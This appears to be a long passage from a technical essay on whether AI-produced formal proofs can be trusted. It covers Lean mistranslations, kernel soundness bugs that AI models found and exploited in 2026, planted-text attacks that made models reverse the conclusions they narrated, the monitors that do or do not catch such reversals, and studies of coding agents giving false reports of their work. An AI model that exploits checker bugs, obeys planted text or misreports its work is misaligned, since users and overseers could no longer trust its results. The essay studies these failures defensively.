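A textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The writer picks one of them, p, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

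p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The writer then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and observes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

This identity holds for any number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N doesn't exist, and neither does r. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator has to refuse in that case, so it must be able to determine whether N exists.

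Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial once k is at least 9. For any computer program, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. A device that solved the halting problem could test one input at a time, but if the program stops on all of them, the search never ends. They show that no other way of using the device works either. The problem gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated.

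If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean still accepts the identity.

The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than the comparison with the halting problem suggests. It applies to a translator that must, for every polynomial, either translate faithfully or correctly declare that no translation exists. It doesn't apply to a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know". Such a translator has lower coverage, but certificate systems already have this limitation.

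The translator also doesn't have to find out whether N exists, because it can assert this in the statement: "There is a smallest n for which the equation has no solution, and the identity holds for r = 1/(n + 1)." A program can write such a sentence for any polynomial. The hard part is then the proof, and if nobody finds one, the system issues no certificate. This makes the explicit version a safer defense against false answers, though Bastounis and colleagues could reasonably object that it changes the meaning, since the textbook assumed that N exists and never asserted it.

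Most translation errors that people find in practice have simpler causes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 formal mathematical statements in which contributors have corrected 291 mistranslations. In at least 83% of these, the written problem was accurate and explicit, and the error was made in translating it. Few came from deep ambiguities like the one about N, so better translators and reviewers could prevent most of them.

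### When a person fixes the statement in advance

The impossibility argument is much weaker when a person chooses the formal statement before the model starts work. The model then only has to find a proof, and the person only has to get one statement right, which doesn't require a method that works for every text. Tests of theorem-proving models usually work this way too. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Compilation* that these tests supply a fixed formal statement, while a translator has to produce one. High scores on them are therefore poor evidence that a model can translate.

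For example, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and published both a written paper and a Lean proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement came from its collection and that OpenAI changed only technical details such as imports and notation. The statement existed before the proof, in a project that requires human review of every contribution.

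Bastounis and colleagues criticize the mismatch between the written argument and the Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. For another estimate, the Lean proof uses a different method and gets a different bound. Lean therefore doesn't confirm these two steps of the paper as written.

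Such mismatches are easy to produce because the model succeeds as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the theorem. For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof relied on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which established the theorem but did not make the written argument correct.

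Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be true, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. A reader can rely on the Lean proof to know whether the equations can break down, but still has to check the paper before using the bound with m + 4 derivatives in another argument.

This distinction is mostly favorable for a language model that answers users' questions, because most users need a true answer more than they need a certificate that follows the model's explanation.

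Many practical systems could use formal statements written in advance. In the storage example, a company could write its rule about outsiders once, have an expert review it, and use it to check thousands of policies. On a Lean forum, Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files" that state a theorem and leave the proof blank, but warns that the target statement may be wrong. A chatbot that answers arbitrary questions can't prepare its statements in advance, because nobody knows what users will ask.

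### Reading and testing statements

The most direct remedy is for an expert to read the formal statement. Anyone competent in Lean would see the zeros in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem and reject it. But a short statement can depend on a long series of definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter for its statement are in around 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard hasn't met anybody who claims to have carefully checked all the exceptional groups on the list.

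Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This makes sense for errors that would make the statement false, such as a definition that accidentally left a group off the list, because a false statement has no proof. But a proof can't expose errors that make a statement weaker, like the altered subtraction in the Goldbach example, and an adversary who wants a misleading theorem will choose that kind of error.

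Tools can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. Qiu and colleagues cite one that narrows 227 connected pieces of Lean to the 14 a reviewer has to understand for the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion.

Using definitions from a reviewed library also helps, because many people have already examined them. But reviewed statements still need testing, as the 291 corrections in *Formal Conjectures* show. Its contributors check that new definitions behave as expected by proving simple facts about them, and the collection contains 2,144 such test statements. They also run automated provers on it. When a prover quickly proves or disproves a supposedly hard problem, the formal statement often contains a mistake. These tests take little effort and work well, but only for aspects of a definition that somebody thought to test or a prover happens to exploit.

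Libraries can also conflict with each other. *FormaTheoria* (2026) notes that two books may use the same name for different objects, so translations that are faithful to each book can't simply be combined. The sources may also contain mistakes, which a faithful translation preserves.

Models can assist reviewers but can't yet replace them. Qiu and colleagues asked six models to judge 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, 110 of which differed in meaning from their sources. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, judging 82.7% of the statements correctly, but it missed about 19% of the faulty ones. With a more detailed prompt it missed only 7%, but 28% of its warnings were false alarms. A correct warning could also come with a wrong explanation. GPT-6 Astra helped to write the reference labels, and humans reviewed the uncertain cases, so mistakes that all these models share may be missing from the figures.

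*LeanTrail*, the tool in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), uses a model only to match a paper's results to Lean statements. For each result, a program selects a short list of possible matches, and the model decides which of them, if any, is correct. Ordinary software then checks whether the project contains a proof of that statement. The tool was right about the status of roughly 92% of 98 results. The model can still choose the wrong statement, but it can't make a statement with no proof count as proved.

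### Comparing independent translations

A system can also have several models translate the same question separately and then test whether their formulas agree. For two formulas A and B, a solver checks whether "A and not B" and "B and not A" are both unsatisfiable, and each result can have its own certificate. If either combination has a solution, the solver returns a specific case in which the translations differ, which is often easier for a person to judge than the formulas.

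This works best when the translations use the same vocabulary. If one model writes "employee" and another writes "staff member", a solver treats them as unrelated until somebody connects them, and that connection is another translation that could be wrong.

In advanced mathematics, logical equivalence alone can't show that a translation is faithful, because any two true theorems imply each other. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a translator that turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many prime numbers". A strong enough prover could prove both statements, and therefore that they are equivalent. An equivalence test must therefore allow only short, simple steps, so it will sometimes reject a faithful translation whose equivalence is harder to prove. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues report in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*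 that their automated measure, BEq+, agrees well with human judgment, but it compares a new formula with a reference translation, which a user's new question won't have.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because different models may make the same mistake, such as forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0. If they all read the same poisoned document, they may all faithfully translate the same false premise. Translating the formula back into ordinary language has similar limits, since somebody still has to check the second translation and compare it with the original question.

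### Labelling premises by source

A poisoned premise needs a different remedy, because even a perfect translation preserves it. The system can label each premise with its source and track which premises the proof uses. The hints in an LRAT proof already list the clauses behind each step, so a simple program can trace the final contradiction back to the original premises. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof depends on.

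In the laboratory example, the answer would come with three sources: the company's rule, the staff register and the project document. The company could then require that claims about the safety course come from the training office's records. The planted sentence would no longer count, so the system would find no proof that Dana may enter.

The program that loads the documents should assign the source labels. If a model assigned them, planted text could cause it to attribute a false sentence to a more reliable source. The model still has to turn each document into formulas, so a reviewer may need to compare an important premise with the passage it came from.

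Strict source rules reduce coverage, since many ordinary arguments need facts that appear in no approved record. VeriCoT's results suggest that the reduction could be large, since hardly any reasoning passed when VeriCoT couldn't add premises. A premise labeled with an approved source can also be false. If an attacker changes the training office's records, or a clerk enters the wrong name, the system will certify the wrong answer.

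## Whether the checker withstands an adversary

A certificate for the right statement is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Between July 22 and August 21, 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least eight flaws that could make Lean accept a proof of a false statement. AI models helped find all eight.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026), an account by one of Lean's developers, reports that they had found very few such flaws in the many years before 2026. But a good record with honest users is weak evidence that a checker can withstand attacks. Honest users will probably never run into a bug that affects one input in a billion, but an adversary chooses the input, so the bug's rarity gives no protection. Security depends on whether the bug exists and whether somebody can find it, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs.

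One soundness bug is usually enough, because an attacker who can get a single contradiction accepted can "prove" anything else as well.

Proofs have also become too long for anybody to read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) compares two projects. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years. Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and took 11 days. A reviewer is unlikely to notice a few strange lines in a proof of that size.

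### What a Lean user has to trust

People and models write Lean proofs in a convenient language, and Lean's front end translates them into a long, fully explicit form for the kernel to check. The front end is outside the trusted base. If it makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result.

Lean's kernel itself has to be correct. Its task is harder than that of an LRAT checker for SAT proofs, which only has to follow hints through a list of clauses, because Lean lets users define new data types and run computations inside proofs.

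The axioms have to be acceptable too. Ordinary Lean proofs use up to three:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` allows a proof to group related objects and treat them as equal.
- `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick a member of any non-empty type without saying which.

An attacker could add a fourth axiom to Lean's standard three that asserts the desired conclusion, so a short program should reject any proof that uses an axiom outside an approved list. The program shouldn't require a proof to use exactly the same axioms as last time. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem that depends on two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and on all three in 4.36.0, although nobody changed the file, because the newer release finds a different proof of a routine fact. An axiom audit also can't detect kernel bugs, since a proof that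 exploits one doesn't need a forbidden axiom.

The kernel runs as an ordinary program, so users also depend on the compiler that built it, the runtime system that manages its memory, and the library that handles its large numbers. Until August 2026, Lean's portable Linux releases included an old version of that library, GMP, with bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases.

Finally, the user has to trust the machine that runs the checker. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. He reports on Xena that his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a much larger machine. There is no sign that this affected the result, but a dishonest supplier who also provides the machine could make it print "accepted" for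 anything. A user who suspects the supplier therefore needs a machine from somebody else.

### The bugs of July and August 2026

On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted. But according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in simpler ways. The bug didn't work against comparator, a tool that Lean's documentation recommends for checking suspicious proofs. Comparator checks a finished proof against a statement the user supplies separately.

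Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even and triple it and add 1 when it's odd. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), reports that on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

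The disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel omitted a check on part of its input. Nanoda made that check but had lacked a different one until its developers added it only a week before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

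Comparator didn't stop this attack. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) therefore urge users who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity, and Lean's developers made six fixes as a result. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) classify three of the six as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible soundness bug. Only one could get past comparator when comparator used the official kernel alone, and nanoda caught all six.

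In August, Selsam reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, which OpenAI's internal models had found. Two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime. De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24, three days after a patch release with the fixes. Lean's notes for that release, version 4.33.1 (2026), give the details:

- One kernel flaw involved stored results of earlier comparisons, which could change the answer to a later one. An OpenAI agent turned it into two distinct exploits, and nanoda rejected both.
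- Another kernel flaw was a test that returned "no" when it should have rejected the input. Nanoda had the same flaw.
- The runtime flaw was a memory error that an attacker could trigger only on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were safe.

According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), all three require a deliberately constructed input and don't matter to people who check only their own code. The developers also added precautions, such as having the kernel recheck some of the rules it generates. By default, the kernel also won't compute numbers larger than 128 MB, so a short malicious proof can't tie up the machine with an enormous number.

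One suggestion was to restrict the programming features that had allowed these inputs to reach the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can bypass the front end in other ways, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

A bug outside the kernel can still mislead a user who relies on the editor. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's blue check marks next to a short, nonsensical proof. The security company had used GPT-5.6 to review code and found a flaw in how Lean handles pieces of text.

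### When several kernels help

In June 2026, slides from Lean (2026) recommended independent kernels because a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug. Both kernels accepted the Collatz disproof, so it produced no disagreement.

An honest mistake gets past two kernels only if a single flawed proof happens to trigger a bug in each. If each kernel wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a million, and the bugs are unrelated, both accept about one in a trillion. An adversary's task is much easier, because they only need to know one usable bug in each kernel and combine them in one proof. If they have an independent 10% chance of knowing such a bug in each kernel, their chance of knowing one in every kernel is 1% with two kernels and 0.001% with five.

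This calculation assumes that the kernels fail independently. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the adversary knows a flaw that all the kernels share. The chance of getting a false proof past k kernels is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ᵏ,

which is about 12% for one kernel, 3% for two and 2% for five. However many kernels the user adds, the chance never falls below 2%. These numbers are invented, but the real flaws of 2026 included both shared and unshared ones.

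| Flaw in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| The bug behind the Collatz disproof | Didn't have it, but an older version had another bug that let the disproof through | Had it too |
| Stored comparisons | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Test that returned "no" | Had it too | Probably didn't have it |
| Memory error in Lean's runtime | Safe | Uses the same runtime |

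Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote the lean4lean kernel in Lean itself so that people could prove theorems about it. Its code closely follows the official kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Other kernels, such as sonanoda, are copies with small changes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* lists it as derived from nanoda. Checking a proof with sonanoda as well as nanoda adds very little protection, because most of nanoda's bugs would be in both.

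Separate code isn't always enough either. Nanoda's developer wrote it independently in another programming language, Rust, and it still had one of the August flaws. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules can overlook the same case.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a test site, now compares 36 checkers, up from five in February, when Breitner posted an update on a Lean forum. Of the 36, 27 accept none of the site's 97 invalid test proofs. Six checkers accept the same invalid proof. Four of these, judging by their names, are probably two pairs of related programs: nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, and metalean-slow and metalean-fast. The tests are public and cover problems that somebody has already thought of, so a perfect score is little evidence that a checker would withstand new attacks.

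A system with several kernels also needs a rule for disagreements. If it accepts a proof when at least one kernel accepts it, each extra kernel gives an attacker another target. Requiring all of them to accept is safer but reduces coverage, because kernels sometimes reject valid proofs. Lean4lean rejects 7 of the Arena's 150 valid tests, including a large one named "navier-stokes-euler". A disagreement might indicate an attack or just a limitation of one kernel, so somebody has to investigate it.

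### A kernel with a consistency proof

On July 30, two days after the Collatz fix, Breitner asked Claude to build a kernel that would justify every step it took in a simpler logic based on set theory. Each accepted proof would then have come with a second, simpler proof that it was right. After a few weeks of Breitner's work, the kernel could handle a large part of Lean's mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. The work still produced a useful tool that translates Lean's more complicated data types into simpler ones, and that tool also caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

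Breitner then set out to prove a theorem about the whole kernel, as others had done for SAT checkers. The result is con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls it the first kernel for Lean that is both written in Lean and proven consistent. In November, when Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people rushed to check it with con-leche.

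The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In a model, each Lean expression stands for a set, and every accepted theorem is true. A contradiction can't be true in any model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. This guarantee covers the kind of programming mistake that caused most of the summer's bugs, including mistakes nobody has discovered yet.

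The guarantee still depends on several things:

- **The set theory has to be consistent.** Hales describes earlier work that translated a version of Lean's logic into the usual set theory plus some very large infinite sets. An inconsistency there would be a crisis for mathematics in general, so this is the least worrying item.
- **The proof about con-leche has to be valid.** The official kernel checked it, which seems circular after that kernel's bugs. But a false result would require a proof that exploited one of the remaining bugs, and both nanoda and lean4lean accept an Arena test called "con-leche", which appears to be the same project.
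- **The compiler, the runtime and the large-number library have to work.** The theorem is about con-leche's Lean code, while a computer runs the machine code that Lean's compiler produces from it.

To reduce the last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime. De Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to appear in both. Because the two kernels share an algorithm, running both protects against faulty compilers and runtimes but not against an error in the theorem about that algorithm. Nanoda is more useful against such an error because its design is separate.

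Lean 4.35.0 includes the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. With `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, plus a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

A similar proof for lean4lean is still in progress. When the Collatz bug appeared, the proof didn't yet cover the part of the kernel that contained it. De Moura thinks an attempt to finish the proof would have exposed the bug, since lean4lean had it too.

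### Do models cheat without being asked?

The summer's events show that a determined person with a strong AI model can defeat a widely used checker. A security advisory from Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". The advisory warns that any system that relies on Lean-checked results from untrusted code could accept false results, much as a company can receive malicious code from a supplier.

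Some people worried that AI agents would exploit bugs in Lean on their own, because that can be easier than finding a proof. Breitner wrote in December that he hadn't seen an agent try this without being explicitly asked to. He had only seen publicity stunts in which somebody made an agent look sneaky.

These accounts are compatible. Breitner's observation is reassuring for a mathematician who asks an ordinary model for a proof, but much less so as evidence about manipulated models, because an adversary who plants instructions or poisons training data can ask the model to exploit the checker. The observation also comes from one developer's experience over a few months, and a successful exploit might have gone unnoticed.

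The Collatz conjecture is one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, so an unexpected disproof attracted experts who helped expose it as false, and finding the bug still took three days. A false proof that a company's storage policy is safe wouldn't surprise anybody, so an attacker would do better to use a bug in the checker's kernel there.

However, these attacks are much harder than planting a false sentence in a document. The attacker has to find a new bug in every kernel the system runs, and each bug stops working once developers fix it. But an attacker who can influence the formal statement or its premises doesn't need a kernel bug.

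### Lean's advice for untrusted proofs

The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

1. **Look for the blue double check marks in the editor.** They are enough for everyday work on honest proofs.
2. **Print the axioms behind the theorem.** This reveals missing steps and unapproved assumptions.
3. **Recheck the compiled proof with `lean4checker`.** The kernel goes through the stored proof again, so it can catch code that avoided the original check.
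4. **Use comparator together with external checkers.** The documentation calls this the "gold standard", and its advice to use comparator covers unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* uses six deceptive Lean files, all of which build without errors, to show why the stages of checking matter. Printing the axioms exposes two. A third skips the kernel during the build, and only rechecking catches it. The other three pass every kernel because they change what the statement means.

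Comparator makes that last kind of deception harder because the user supplies the statement. In May 2025, Rute had asked for a tool like this that would confirm that a proof establishes a reference statement using only permitted axioms, and for developers to treat any wrong acceptance as seriously as a kernel bug. Comparator is still no sounder than the kernels it runs, as the Collatz disproof showed. Since then, comparator's public website has run nanoda by default, and Lean's developers track nanoda's updates daily.

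For a language model that produces Lean proofs, this advice implies a fairly simple setup. A program outside the model's control should store the statement, the list of permitted axioms and the checkers, and the model should be able to submit only the proof. The checkers should be the latest versions, run in a sandbox, and include at least one with a separate design. The system should treat a checker's crash or timeout as a rejection.

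It should also keep the proofs it accepts. After the July and August fixes, anyone with stored proofs could recheck them to find out whether an earlier acceptance had depended on one of the bugs. Stored proofs may need some maintenance, since Artificial Wasteland found that 2 of its 26 Lean files no longer compiled in the newest release. Rechecking also can't undo actions that someone has already taken based on a false proof.

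## From the checked result to the answer a user reads

Even if the formal statement is right, its premises are true, and a sound checker has accepted the certificate, an adversary can still interfere with narration, the step in which a model writes the answer. Huang and Deng ran the most direct test of this step so far.

### One verdict, three possible answers

Huang and Deng write the path from a question q to an answer a as a chain, with φ for the formula, v for the verdict and c for its certificate:

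q → φ → (v, c) → v → a

A fixed rule, ρ, gives the meaning of each verdict. The formula describes a violation of some requirement, so ρ(unsatisfiable) is "the requirement holds" and ρ(satisfiable) is "the requirement fails".

Their example has three clauses: (x or y), (not x) and (not y). The last two make both variables false, which violates the first, so the formula is unsatisfiable. To give the formula a meaning, let x mean "the request has a staff login" and y mean "the request has a guest pass", and suppose a storage system admits only requests with at least one of them. The formula then describes a request that is admitted with neither, and the verdict shows that no such request exists.

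An answer usually restates the verdict and then draws a conclusion from it. If the model reads planted text while it writes, the answer can go wrong in two ways:

- In a stealthy failure, the model reports the verdict correctly but reverses the conclusion. It writes that the formula is unsatisfiable, but that requests can get in with neither a login nor a pass.
- In a compliant failure, the model reverses both. It writes that the formula is satisfiable, so requests can get in with neither.

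A stealthy answer contradicts itself, but a reader who doesn't know that "unsatisfiable" is good news here won't notice.

### How often planted text reversed the conclusion

Huang and Deng tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The formulas had 8 or 10 variables, few enough to confirm every verdict without trusting the solver. For a satisfiable formula, a program tested the solver's assignment against each clause. For an unsatisfiable formula, it tried all 256 or 1,024 possible assignments instead of checking a proof. Huang and Deng told the model in the prompt what each verdict meant and that an independent check had confirmed it, so the model only had to report the result.

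The planted text was blunt or subtle and appeared either inside the formula or in a note beside the verdict, which makes four types. Each model saw each type with 24 formulas, for 120 trials per type. The attacker couldn't change the verdict, the checker or the developer's standing instructions to the model.

When the system returned the checked verdict directly, the answer was always right. The design guarantees this, so it isn't really a measurement. When the models narrated the verdict instead, four of them were always correct without planted text, and Llama reversed 4 of 240 verdicts. With planted text, the models reversed 295 of 480 conclusions, or 61%.

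| Model | Conclusions reversed (%) | Reversed despite a warning (%) | Gave in to an insistent user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81 | 14 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 24 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53 | 6 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28 | 1 | 23 |
| All five | 61 | 14 | – |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the user claimed that the opposite answer was right. DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the formulas by itself and ran out of time. gpt-oss was the only model that never gave in to the user, but it was also the model most often misled by planted text, so resistance to one kind of pressure is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to another.

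The four types succeeded between 47% and 71% of the time. Blunt text was more effective inside the formula, and subtle text in the note. The types differed much more within a single model. One type never misled Qwen and another misled it 58% of the time, so a developer who tested only the first would have concluded that Qwen was immune.

Huang and Deng argue that the models weren't simply obeying commands, because the subtlest type of text contained no commands and was among the most effective. But that text did include a polite request, which weakens their argument.

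They then warned the model in its instructions that the formula and notes were untrusted and that only the checked verdict counted. Reversals fell to 14%. Two further attacks, written by someone who knew about the warning, still succeeded 43% and 22% of the time.

With the warning, stealthy failures fell from about 35% of all answers to 7.5%. These are reversals in which the model had restated the verdict correctly. Compliant failures fell almost as steeply, so the stealthy share of reversals only dropped from 57% to 53%. Huang and Deng's own counts therefore contradict their claim that the warning barely helps against stealthy failures.

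### Which monitor catches a reversal

Another defense is a monitor, a program that compares the model's answer with something else and blocks the answer if the two don't match. Huang and Deng analyze three monitors. The table shows what each does when the checked verdict is "unsatisfiable", which means the requirement holds.

| Answer | Restated verdict | Conclusion | Verdict monitor | Consistency monitor | Conclusion monitor |
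|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | unsatisfiable | holds | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Stealthy failure | unsatisfiable | fails | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Compliant failure | satisfiable | fails | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The verdict monitor compares the restated verdict with the checked one. In a stealthy failure, both verdicts are "unsatisfiable", as in a faithful answer, so the monitor can't reject the failure without also rejecting faithful answers.

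The consistency monitor compares the two parts of the answer. In a compliant failure these are "satisfiable" and "fails", the same as in a faithful answer about a satisfiable formula, so the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases without the checked verdict.

The conclusion monitor compares the conclusion with ρ(v), the one that follows from the checked verdict. Huang and Deng prove that it catches every reversal and never rejects a correct conclusion, and that no monitor can do this without access to both the conclusion and the checked verdict. The other two monitors together would also catch every reversal, because an answer that passes both has the right verdict and a conclusion that fits it.

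The theorem is nearly true by definition, but it has a practical use. A developer would naturally test whether the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly, and in this experiment that test would have missed more than half of the reversals.

### Displaying the conclusion directly

The conclusion monitor has to compute ρ(v) before comparing it with the model's conclusion, so the system might as well display ρ(v) and discard the model's conclusion. Huang and Deng prove that perfect monitoring and perfect replacement are each possible exactly when a program can compute the answer from the verdict. If the formula is faithful and the checker is sound, the displayed conclusion is right no matter what the model writes.

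In practice, it is easier to have a program write the conclusion than to monitor the one the model writes, because the program doesn't have to interpret any prose. The models in the experiment had to end each answer with two lines in a fixed format, which a program can read. When a model answers in ordinary prose, the monitor has to work out what the model concluded, and if the monitor is another model, planted text might mislead it too.

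For the storage question, the company could save three sentences along with the formal statement:

- **Unsatisfiable, certificate accepted:** "No request from outside the company network can read the private files."
- **Satisfiable, assignment confirmed:** "The following request from outside can read the private files", with the request itself copied from the solver's output.
- **Anything else:** "The system could not settle this question."

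The third sentence is for timeouts and rejected certificates. Huang and Deng included only formulas that the solver could decide, so their rule does not cover either case.

Reporting the verdict in full sentences is safer than answering "yes" or "no". The same verdict means "yes" if the user asked whether the files are safe and "no" if the user asked whether outsiders can read them. If a model chooses between the two, planted text could reverse the answer. A person should write the sentences when they write the formal statement. Any mistake in them is a translation error like those discussed earlier, which this defense doesn't catch.

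Some systems that use AI to write proofs about software already judge success this way. *RAIN* (2026), which uses agents to write proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, ignores the agent's final message and relies on a separate program, whose checks resemble those of Lean's comparator. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) likewise scores only its own test program's result, even if the agent says the work is complete. A run without a final summary counts as undecided.

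### Misreporting without an attacker

Models can misreport their own work, which is another reason, besides planted text, to keep the model away from the conclusion. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports in which coding agents told developers what they had done. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported.

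They also analyzed 339 claims that agents took back or corrected after a user objected. In 21, the agent had misstated the outcome of a check. In 12, it had credited real work or a real result to the wrong version of something. For example, one agent reported that a repaired system was running in production and healthy, but the healthy result came from the previous version.

A user can mistake a valid proof about last month's storage policy for a proof about today's. The displayed answer should therefore identify the exact file and version that the checker read, and a program should fill in those details.

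Monitoring free text works fairly well in these conditions, though it makes errors that comparing two recorded verdicts does not. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares a report with the records of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when they just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. Nobody had written those reports to deceive the detector, however, so an attacker would probably get more than 13% of unfaithful claims past it.

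Models can also misinterpret a tool's output. *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) gave a model the raw output of JBMC, a verification tool for Java programs, on 32 tasks. On average, correct verdicts rose from 12.7 to 22, but wrong ones rose from 1 to 7 because the model left far fewer tasks undecided. A stricter procedure, which accepted a reported error only if running the program reproduced it, settled 89 of the full set of 111 tasks, all correctly. The model hadn't seen whether the errors were reproducible, so it might have done better with that information.

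### Would stronger models do better?

Probably, but nobody seems to have published a replication of the narration experiment on stronger models. Huang and Deng left out frontier systems, partly because those systems' outputs vary between runs. The system cards discussed earlier show that frontier models resist planted instructions far better than these five models did. However, two papers from November 2026 suggest that standard injection tests can miss attacks of this kind.

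In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, 40 standard office tasks with planted instructions. None of the attacks succeeded. They then generated a variant of each attack that stayed on the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition, and changed only the content of a reply or tool call. Seven of the 40 variants (17.5%) succeeded.

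A reversed narration has a similar effect, because the model does everything the user asked for and only the content is wrong. Chang and colleagues point out that checking only which tools an agent uses can't show that the agent's final response is correct. An agent asked for a summary still produces one if it reports an invoice total of $50 instead of $500.

The other paper, *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), measured wrong actions rather than wrong reports. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, on 90 cases in which text was planted to distort a task already in progress. Without defenses, attacks succeeded 11% to 23% of the time, depending on the model.

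With a filter that removed suspicious text, the success rate fell to 2.4% for direct attempts to change the agent's goal, but it was still 9.5% for false claims about the meaning of a displayed result and 12.1% for false claims about the current facts. An attack on narration closely resembles a false claim about what a result means, so filters may protect narration less well than they protect the agent's goal.

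Zhang and colleagues also tried marking all tool output as outside data, which resembles the warning in the narration experiment. This lowered the average success rate only from 17.0% to 15.6%. In some runs that they analyzed more closely, GLM-5 accepted false claims about what results meant more often with the marking (18.6%) than without it (7.1%).

These figures suggest that the rate for current frontier models is well below 61% but above zero. The exact rate hardly matters for yes-or-no questions, because a few lines of code can display the conclusion directly. It matters more for answers that a model has to write.

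### Binding numbers to their source

A program can also check the numbers in an answer. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a method for chatbots that answer questions from a database. The model has to attach a record's identifier to each number it takes from the database. Before the answer appears, the display program looks up each record and compares the values. It adds a mark to the number if they match and a warning if they don't. A number without an identifier gets no mark.

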